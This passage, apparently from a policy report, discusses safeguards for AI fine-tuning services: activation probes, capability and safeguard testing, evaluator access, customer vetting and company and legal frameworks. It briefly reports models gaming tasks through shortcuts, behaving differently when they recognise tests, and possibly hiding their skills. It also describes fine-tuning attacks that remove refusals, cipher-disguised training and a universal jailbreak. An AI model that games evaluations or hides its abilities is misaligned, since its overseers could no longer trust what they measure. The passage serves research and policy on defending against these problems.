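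### Detectors that run while customers use the copy

Some harmful copies will pass every check before release, and the provider then has to catch them in use. A second language model can read the traffic, but according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it is a small classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed.

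Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested probes on the problem that worried Greenblatt, where a copy has learned something its monitors can't interpret. They fine-tuned many copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, some for legitimate purposes and others to answer harmful requests in disguised form. They then trained a single probe on activations from several copies. It identified 100% of the harmful requests when the kind of disguise was familiar, and between 96.8% and 99.5% when it was not. Its accuracy on the legitimate copies was at least 99.6%.

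Other monitors were less dependable. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost none of the harmful requests. A Claude model with explicit instructions to watch for disguised messages caught all of them for some disguises but only 45.8% for one. The fine-tuned copies caught 87.4% to 99.9% when asked to judge the requests, but a provider could hardly rely on a monitor that the customer has trained.

The probe's success on unfamiliar disguises is encouraging, because a provider could not build a new detector for every customer. However, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly until the researchers added at least one family of disguises to its training examples. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. They also tested the harmful copies only with harmful requests. A detector that reacted to the disguise and ignored the meaning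 would have scored just as well on those requests, but it might constantly flag the biotechnology company's shorthand.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a more recent probe for long computer security tasks, built for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe was trained on more than a million labeled conversation segments. It scores every token, so the provider can intervene partway through an answer. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 monitoring the text. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, assuming that every attack flagged by the end of the response is blocked. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra chip for the probe, text generation slowed by only 0.6%.

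The 93.1% was measured at a threshold that let the probe flag up to 5% of benign conversations. The benign conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers would presumably see fewer interruptions. But a security firm's everyday work is difficult in the same way, and at 5% a firm with 200 sessions a day would have ten interrupted. Alfano and colleagues warn that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. They also trained the probe on activations from Beam itself, not from customers' fine-tuned copies. The results from Youstra and colleagues suggest that such a probe should be trained on many different fine-tuned copies and then tested on copies that were not used in training.

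## Tests that assess what fine-tuning access could yield

A detection rate describes one safeguard, so before a company sells fine-tuning, it also needs to know how capable its model becomes without any safeguards and how much of that capability a customer can get through the live service. In a ceiling test, testers work without safeguards to make the model as capable as they can in a dangerous subject. In a live-service test, they use a customer's account and have to get past the provider's checks.

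Tests of capability and tests of safeguards can give opposite results. A fine-tuning service may offer a very capable model but block almost every harmful job, or it may have no working checks but offer a model too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also separates claims about capability from claims about safeguards, and recommends that evaluators state which kind they are testing.

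### How capable the model becomes without safeguards

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training systems and did not release the fine-tuned models.

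Fine-tuning easily reduced the refusal rate to nearly 0% and left general ability about the same. On a set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The version trained for biology exceeded the experts' score of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

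Wallace and colleagues compared their versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with three open-weight models. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with them on four more tests.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on unwritten laboratory know-how, worse on the company's other tests, about equal on average in the SecureBio tests | Worse or equal on every test |
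| Open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking) | Generally the best, often by a small margin; about 3–5 points better than DeepSeek in the SecureBio tests | No comparison |

Training for hacking achieved very little. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could perhaps make that many attempts in private, but they would be hard to hide on somebody else's live system.

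OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either biology and chemistry or hacking. That finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

All the models in the study are now far behind the frontier, so its scores are weak evidence about a current model. The method is still useful, and it applies fairly well to a closed model sold with fine-tuning. A customer would have less control over training than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined, but would be training a stronger model and would not need to own the training infrastructure, because the provider rents it out.

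### Why the measured ceiling can be too low

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps; for example, it contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, and they didn't retrain it on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Leaving out those documents may not have mattered much in biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. But the two models differ in other ways too, so this single comparison is only weak evidence about what restoring the missing data would do.

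How much computing the testers spend on each task matters as well. OpenAI's playbook cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the institute had measured a lower bound and not a ceiling. OpenAI also recommends reporting what a success costs, where testers can measure success over repeated attempts:

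expected cost of one success = cost of an attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. Someone who saw only the 2% success rate might think the model is harmless, even though many criminals could afford that.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the body since renamed CAISI, recommends fine-tuning as one way to get the best performance out of a model in a test. It also recommends that, if real attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer allow for the difference when interpreting the result. It gives no formula for this, and it is hard to see how it could, since nobody knows how much another million dollars would raise a given model's score.

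The comparison with other open models, by contrast, may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenAI's model and tested its rivals as released. With the same training, those rivals would probably have done better. This makes the study stronger evidence for releasing gpt-oss than its scores suggest, but it doesn't make the ceiling any more certain.

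### What to record in a test of the live service

A ceiling test leaves out everything that makes a fine-tuning API different from a download. A live-service test has to include all of it.

General guidance on safeguards covers much of this. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind.
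2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It collects evidence that they work, with outside parties either producing the evidence or checking it.
4. It plans regular retesting.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

The AI Security Institute divides safeguards into those that keep attackers out of a system, those that stop attackers from getting harmful output once they are in, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. On a fine-tuning service, identity checks keep attackers out, while data screening, tests of the fine-tuned model and traffic filters apply to people who already have an account. The institute also gives the launch of a fine-tuning API as an example of a change that calls for new testing.

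The next table lists what a test of the live service should set in advance or record. Some items come from published guidance, and the others are inferences from how fine-tuning services work.

| Item | What to fix or record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' permissions | Base model, training methods and settings, number of accounts, knowledge of the safeguards | U.S. AI Safety Institute, on access and information |
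| Safeguards switched on | Each check, its version and its threshold | AI Security Institute and OpenAI, on listing safeguards and their configuration |
| Harmful compliance | Share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the copy answers | Adapted from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which recommends a defined task and measure of success |
| Capability kept | Quality of the copy's answers compared with the ceiling test | Inference |
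| Cost | Money, computing, expert hours and number of attempts | OpenAI and U.S. AI Safety Institute, on budgets, resources and time |
| Rejected jobs | Harmful and harmless jobs stopped, and the check that stopped each | Inference |
| Time until detection | Hours and harmful answers before the provider would have acted | Inference |

Testers need to measure how good a fine-tuned copy's answers are, as well as how often it complies, because it may answer every harmful request but get most of the answers wrong. This could happen if the testers had to distort its training to get past a check.

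Testers should also submit legitimate jobs as a control, because a service that rejected every file would get a perfect score against harmful jobs. Some of the legitimate jobs should contain data that resembles the biotechnology company's laboratory records. To measure the time until detection fairly, the provider's monitoring staff should not know which accounts belong to testers.

An invented example shows why the items belong together. Testers submit 20 harmful jobs and three get through. Each of the three copies handles 200 harmful requests before the provider notices, answers 80% of them, and gives answers as useful as the unprotected model's 90% of the time. Then

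useful answers per copy = 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144

An attacker who needed 300 useful answers would have to obtain three copies, which takes about 20 jobs. If the provider bans an account whenever it detects a harmful copy, the attacker also needs at least three identities. If the provider instead detects each copy after 20 requests, each copy yields about 14 useful answers, and the attacker needs 21 copies, about 140 jobs and at least 21 identities. A test that measured only the compliance rate would miss this difference, because the rate is 80% in both cases.

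The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. Running the same jobs with one check switched off at a time would show which checks the protection depends on. The developer in the example safety case could combine such results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers. But testers should report runs with a check switched off separately from the others, since no customer would use the service in that state.

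### What failed and successful attacks show

A single successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed with the time and resources the testers recorded. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking queries OpenAI had supplied. This showed that the safeguards, as tested, did not reliably stop experts. OpenAI cites the case in its playbook to argue that tests should account for attackers who have their own tools.

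Failed attacks are harder to interpret. They show that particular people with a particular budget didn't find a way through. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 ÷ n. After 30 failed jobs, up to about 9.5% of similar jobs might still get through, and it takes about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%. Even that limit applies only to jobs like the ones the testers tried. A real attacker may have a better idea, and one who finds a method that works can use it again or sell it. Egler and colleagues could reproduce published attacks that got past OpenAI's checks, but a provider that blocked all of those would still not know how it would fare against an unpublished one.

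Failures are more convincing when the testers had advantages that attackers lack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests compensating for gaps in testers' skill or resources by making their task easier, for instance by giving them more access or splitting a complex task into parts. If skilled people who know every threshold submit hundreds of jobs and still get nothing useful, an amateur with one account will probably fail too. The hacking results for gpt-oss are somewhat more convincing for this reason, because OpenAI's researchers had far better training systems than most attackers and the model still couldn't get through a simulated network without hints.

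Extra help also makes a tester's success weaker evidence of what ordinary customers could do. OpenAI warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is, which is a fair point even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's answer is to find the lowest level of access at which an attack works. If testers succeed only when they can see the classifier's scores, the provider should keep those scores secret, but the problem is much more urgent if they succeed with an ordinary account.

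Testers also need to confirm that a success is real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A ceiling test could go wrong in the same way. In a live-service test, a relevant expert has to check that the copy's answers are correct and would help an attacker, because an automated grader may give credit for nonsense that sounds confident.

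### Who can run such tests

A company can run both kinds of test itself, and OpenAI largely ran its own ceiling test of gpt-oss. Outside evaluators depend on the access the company gives them. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. They generally define white-box access to include fine-tuning, but in their detailed lists they class training on the evaluator's own data as gray-box. There, they reserve white-box for evaluators who can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that determines what training rewards.

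| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, including a version without refusals and with classifiers switched off | Minor updates and low-risk models | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on any data, and a view of token probabilities and classifier responses | Large jumps in capability | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, custom loss functions and full access to the classifiers | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the result | More than 20 business days |

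Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks, but evaluators have often had much less access. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That may be enough to find obvious weaknesses by prompting, but it leaves little time to train a copy, test it, find out what went wrong and train another.

AL2 suits a ceiling test better than a live-service test. Fine-tuning at that level is unfiltered, so the evaluator's data isn't screened as a customer's would be. An evaluator can learn what the model could do after training, but not whether the provider would have stopped the job. To learn both, a company has to give evaluators unfiltered access and ordinary customer accounts.

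Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues for deeper access. Apollo specializes in detecting deception by AI models, and it worries that a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model's written reasoning does not always reveal this awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in the activations of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, but the model put it into words in only 0.8%.

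Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get, at a minimum, the model's full written reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also argues that outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from such a standard.

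Its figures support deeper access for studying whether a model misbehaves, but they are less informative about whether a model hides its skills, which could spoil a ceiling test. When Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge, the model still answered between 99.6% and 100% of the questions correctly, although its reasoning showed clear signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples. So GPT-5.5 apparently did not hold back, but a later model might, and evaluators who can only prompt would have trouble telling. Fine-tuning can help because training a model on a task may bring out an ability that it didn't show when prompted.

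### Theft, tampering and the proposed remedies

Deeper access gives evaluators, or anyone who steals their passwords, more to misuse. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each type of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google. They rate the risk of theft as high for permission to read a model's weights and medium for permission to change them. But they consider permission to change weights the riskiest type of access overall, with high ratings for tampering, getting around safeguards, harmful use of the model and access that outlasts its authorization.

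The ratings are indicative and draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also group fine-tuning with direct changes to a model's weights, which probably makes a fine-tuning API look riskier than it is. An evaluator who trains a separate copy cannot alter the model everyone else uses, and the company can delete the copy afterwards. The remaining danger is that someone uses the copy to do harm or publishes the method that produced it.

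Giving evaluators a model's weights creates a risk that the weights will leak. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works through an API has no weights to leak, though Charnock and colleagues note that detailed outputs such as token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. They also point out that the evaluator's training data and notes could help attackers if leaked, and that someone who tests models for several companies may carry one company's secrets to another.

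Hurel and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues propose similar remedies:

- Evaluators work through an API, on the company's premises or in secure hardware from which they can't export weights.
- They do any fine-tuning in an isolated environment, and the company logs their sessions.
- The company vets evaluators, gives them only the access their task requires, and makes their credentials expire automatically.
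- Contracts cover confidentiality, destruction of data, and how quickly evaluators must report a dangerous finding.

These measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues expect some companies to lack people with the right experience. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. Draft EU rules would give the European Commission access for its own evaluations that covers weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider's employees have (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

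### Why evaluators' access should differ from customers'

A company can reasonably give vetted evaluators unfiltered fine-tuning while refusing to sell even filtered fine-tuning to the public. There may be five evaluators and 50,000 customers. The company knows what the evaluators plan to do, limits how long they have, and can require them to work in an environment that no copy of the model can leave. Evaluators also have a reason to report what they find, which a dishonest customer would want to hide.

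For the same reason, a trouble-free evaluation is poor evidence that public access would be safe. If five vetted people use an unprotected copy for a month and nothing goes wrong, this mainly shows that the company chose them well. Evidence about what customers could do has to come from what the evaluators managed to do with the same permissions customers would have.

Evaluators should, however, have at least as much fine-tuning access as customers. Charnock and colleagues cite a recommendation by the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. Otherwise, thousands of customers could train a model in ways that no independent tester had been able to try.

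Evaluators with ordinary accounts need legal protection too, because testing a provider's safeguards may mean deliberately breaking its terms of service. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests waiving those terms and the testers' legal liability, and Hurel and colleagues propose similar protection for good-faith research. Whoever grants the waiver should not tell the monitoring team which accounts belong to the testers, or the measured time until detection will be much too short.

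## What company frameworks and laws require

After a company tests its fine-tuning service, it must decide what result is good enough. Four companies have published documents relevant to this decision, but none of the documents specifies a passing result.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses restrictions on fine-tuning as one way to limit misuse, but it is a research paper rather than a commitment, and it describes its whole approach as exploratory. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) includes a promise about fine-tuning. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company protects models that could help people build weapons, and its current framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI has two documents in force, the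 voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements.

| Document | Trigger | What it requires for fine-tuning | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's paper | The model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities | Company staff might run the training and test the result | Attacks on the safeguards by testers with extra advantages | An access review, with no named person or body |
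| NVIDIA's framework | The model exceeds the most advanced models in existence | Restrictions on "at-will" fine-tuning without safeguards | A detailed risk assessment, benchmarks and expert attacks | An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |
| Anthropic's 2025 report | The model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to get or use weapons of mass destruction, or Anthropic can't rule this out | A review before Anthropic offers it | Seven factors, including known jailbreaks and the state of access controls | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
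| Anthropic's current policy | A similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Nothing specific | Regular Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" capability | A new assessment if fine-tuning makes the old one inapplicable | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
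| OpenAI's governance framework | Risk tiers for each type of harm | Nothing specific | A documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable | As under the Preparedness Framework |

NVIDIA's promise is the most direct, but it covers very little at present. Simkin and colleagues want to make it harder to use NVIDIA's fine-tuning tool, NeMo Customizer, to train a frontier model on dangerous tasks or reduce its refusals. The promise covers no other product, and NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models when they wrote it. Under their definition, a model that only matched the best existing ones would not count as frontier, although it could be just as dangerous. They also don't name the safeguards or explain how NVIDIA would test them. If engineers evaluate a top-risk model for one narrow use and technically restrict it to that use, its rating can drop by one level, and the head of a business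 unit can then approve it. The restriction would have to survive fine-tuning to justify the lower rating.

Anthropic's 2025 report gives fine-tuning as its example of a new form of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce. Before Anthropic offers such access, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, must consider the seven factors. One is whether classifiers, monitoring and access controls still work on every product, and this factor would apply directly to customers' fine-tuned copies. However, the officer only has to consider the factors, and Anthropic does not specify which findings would rule out a service.

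Most of the evidence in that report comes from people who could only prompt the model. In a public challenge, 339 testers got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past it on all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The answers testers obtained were also less detailed than those of a model without refusals. On one question they averaged 6.0 points for detail, while that model's answers averaged 9.6, partly because testers moved on as soon as they had passed. Fine-tuning might not reduce quality in this way, judging by the Llama models that Bowen and colleagues trained to comply.

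Anthropic does not mention customer fine-tuning in its current policy. It promises to maintain or improve the protections described in the 2025 report, and lists classifiers, controls on trusted users, testing and security. It is unclear whether the protections still include the officer's review of new forms of access. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products, which presumably include fine-tuning services, nor theft of their weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For more capable models, the recommendations also cover unauthorized modification, but a customer who pays to train a copy has permission to modify it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

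The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. This is fair for most decisions, since Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve a Risk Report only when the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in it. The policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

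OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer about when to reassess a model. It gives enabling fine-tuning as an example of a change that can make earlier reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inapplicable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards on the released model sufficiently minimized the risk. That finding did not cover copies trained by customers.

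ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not specifying what level of assurance would suffice, or whether "High" means helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, which may address this.

OpenAI does not mention customer fine-tuning in its governance framework. It promises to document foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety might stop holding, and opening the model to fine-tuning would be an obvious one to list. It also promises to update its report to EU authorities if further training materially changes a model's capabilities. Fine-tuning that only removed a model's refusals might not trigger an update on that ground, because it would add no knowledge, but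 OpenAI also promises an update if changes in a model's use materially increase risk.

These gaps are typical of company frameworks, which are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them a median score of 21% for how they treat risks. A framework combining the companies' best practices would have scored 54%. The paper also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

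### Letting the company's own staff run the training

Shah and colleagues suggest that a provider might have customers submit datasets to an internal team instead of letting them train a dangerous model themselves. The team would train the model, test the result and then go back to the customer. This would prevent anyone from adding dangerous capabilities without oversight.

Unlike an automatic service, such a team could ask the biotechnology company what an abbreviation in its laboratory records means, test the copy on questions suited to the data, and retrain it if refusals had weakened. Shah and colleagues mention two tools that would help. The team could mix safety examples into the customer's data, or it could use Safe LoRA, a method that confines parameter-efficient training to changes that appear not to affect a model's safety training. Shah and colleagues consider fine-tuning harder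 to monitor than prompting, partly because attackers have more options. A provider also has fewer ways to respond. It can quietly switch a suspicious user's conversation to a weaker model, but a training job has no equally simple substitute.

Staff time limits how many customers a provider could serve this way. If each job took four hours, 10,000 jobs a year would need about 22 full-time employees, while 200 jobs from a few approved customers would need less than half of one person's time. Google has sold fine-tuning more widely than this procedure suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that customers could fine-tune on Google's cloud platform.

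An internal team would not solve the detection problem by itself, because its members could miss a disguised dataset just as an automatic auditor could. They would also have no control over what the customer later asked the fine-tuned copy unless the provider monitored its use. Some customers would refuse to let the team read their confidential laboratory records.

### Vetting a customer step by step

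Customer vetting shifts part of the question from the data to the person who submits it. Shah and colleagues borrow much of their procedure from banks and gene-synthesis companies, which have long had to decide whom to serve. Combined with Anthropic's practice for trusted users, it gives roughly these steps:

1. The provider establishes the customer's identity from a government document and checks lists of known terrorists. For higher-risk customers, a bank would also search news reports and find out who ultimately owns the company.
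2. It examines the institution. Anthropic looks at whether an organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Gene-synthesis companies in the US have guidance to verify that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.
3. The customer explains the purpose in a written statement, much as scientists submit risky experiments to a review committee. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed to judge both how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial its intended use would be.
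4. The two sides agree on the permitted use. For fine-tuning, this should cover the base model, the kind of training data and the people who may use the finished copy.
5. The provider monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Banks look for sudden increases in volume, changes of ownership and connections from sanctioned countries.
6. It removes customers who evade monitoring or let unauthorized people use the account. For a fine-tuning customer, it should also disable every copy the customer has trained.

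The fourth step matters more for fine-tuning than for prompting, because an honest company may unknowingly put a weakened copy into a public chatbot that unvetted people can use.

When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. A fine-tuning provider could similarly remove customers who divide one training job among several accounts. Simkin and colleagues propose identity checks for users with "high output needs", but a volume threshold would work poorly for fine-tuning even if nobody split jobs, because a harmful job can be small.

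### Arguments over access for verified users

Vetting lets a provider serve the people whom general safeguards hinder most, such as vaccine developers. Anthropic exempts some users from its real-time classifiers if their legitimate work requires it. Anthropic also expects exemptions to help security, since honest users who can apply for one have less reason to look for jailbreaks. Vetting also reduces the number of people who could misuse the service, as would Greenblatt's proposal to sell fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts.

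Shah and colleagues describe a way to vet fewer people. Everyone could use the full model, and the provider would require permission only when someone tried to use a dangerous capability. On a fine-tuning service, that check would have to happen when a customer uploads data on a sensitive subject, before training changes the model. A restaurant chain that fine-tunes on customer reviews would not have to justify its use.

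Under the policy it had in 2025, Anthropic could share a less protected model with trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance. That standard is demanding for fine-tuning, because if a vetted customer is exempt from the classifiers and has also trained away the model's refusals, almost all the assurance has to come from vetting, account security and monitoring.

One drawback of the steps above is that they reduce privacy, since the provider collects identity documents, ownership records and a history of past requests. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such checks impose on privacy and add friction. A biotechnology company might also have to reveal a research plan before it has filed a patent. The provider could limit the harm by deleting documents once it has made a decision, but it must keep some records of use for monitoring to work.

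Vetting also tends to favor established institutions. A university laboratory can easily show its legitimacy, while an independent researcher or a new company may have only a plan to show. Shah and colleagues note that a provider may have to prohibit VPNs, which hide a user's location, to make location checks trustworthy. That would exclude some people who use VPNs for their own safety. Rules based on high-risk countries could shut out honest scientists in places that most need vaccines. A provider could let such applicants work through a known institution or offer them training by its own staff.

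The risk from stolen accounts grows with the size of the program. Suppose a provider approves 500 organizations, each gives 20 people a login or key, and thieves obtain one in a thousand of these each year. The provider should then expect about 10 thefts a year, or one if each organization had only two keys. Few thieves would want to build a weapon, but some might sell the stolen access to someone who did. Anthropic requires trusted users to meet security standards, monitors their use and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. It considers harm from stolen accounts unlikely but does not publish an estimate.

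These checks mainly establish that an institution is honest, so a dishonest employee there would pass most of them. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security must withstand, reasoning that relatively few of its employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to customers, since 500 organizations with 20 users each would give 10,000 people the chance to misuse an exemption. Requiring a second person at the institution to approve each training job would help, unless the two were working together.

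### What the laws ask of a fine-tuning service

California's SB 53 covers fine-tuning because it defines deployment to include making a frontier model available to others for modification as well as use. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves it to each developer to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. A company could plausibly conclude that no single customer's fine-tuned copy is substantially modified, even if thousands of copies together change the risk.

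Developers must follow what they publish, so it matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI's framework for California is its governance framework, which does not mention customer fine-tuning. The sentence about reassessing a model before enabling fine-tuning is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond legal requirements in places. The governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so the omission of customer fine-tuning from its main policy does not settle what it has promised California.

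SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a provider that stopped a dishonest customer before anyone came to harm usually wouldn't have to report the attempt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law sets a specific test for fine-tuning services or requires a developer to test its model both with and without safeguards.

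The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand adversaries, and it gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. How robust they must be depends partly on how the company releases the model. Of these rules, the Code comes closest to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, although it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

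The Code also comes close to requiring tests with and without safeguards. Signatories must measure capabilities with about as much effort as a realistic attacker would make, and separately assess how well their safeguards work. After release, they generally must give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The template framework for companies in METR (2025), based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, has a separate heading for the effectiveness of safeguards. But a company can comply with the Code's testing requirements without publishing the two sets of results side by side, and the Code does not require a separate test of every customer's copy.

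### Who is responsible after a customer modifies a model

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common estimate for the computing in a training job is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

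Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on 10 million tokens of data takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁶ operations, the level at which SB 53 starts to apply, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than 500,000 times what the customer used. Practically no customer of a fine-tuning API would reach that threshold, even one who removed all of the model's refusals.

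California's law has a similar effect. Its duties fall on whoever trained the frontier model, so the original developer keeps them for the model it sells through a fine-tuning service. For OpenAI, the responsible companies are OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. Holding the developer responsible makes sense when it hosts the service, since it can inspect the training, test the fine-tuned copy and shut it down, but less sense when a cloud platform sells the model and the developer cannot see customers' data or traffic. Anthropic's 2025 report requires the company to document how its models meet the ASL-3 criteria even on a partner's platform, but Anthropic keeps those documents confidential.

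Customers are still responsible for what they do with a copy. Anyone who uses one to commit a crime is liable for it, and a company that builds a product on one may have its own duties under the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers' efforts to limit a model's knowledge can fail if someone adds dual-use knowledge during fine-tuning. It also suggests that companies building on a model may need their own classifiers and user monitoring. A contract can assign those tasks to the customer, but it does not release the developer from its own duties under either law. These rules do not settle how a court would divide liability if an honest customer's copy with weakened safeguards helped a stranger cause harm.

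## What providers have offered and withdrawn

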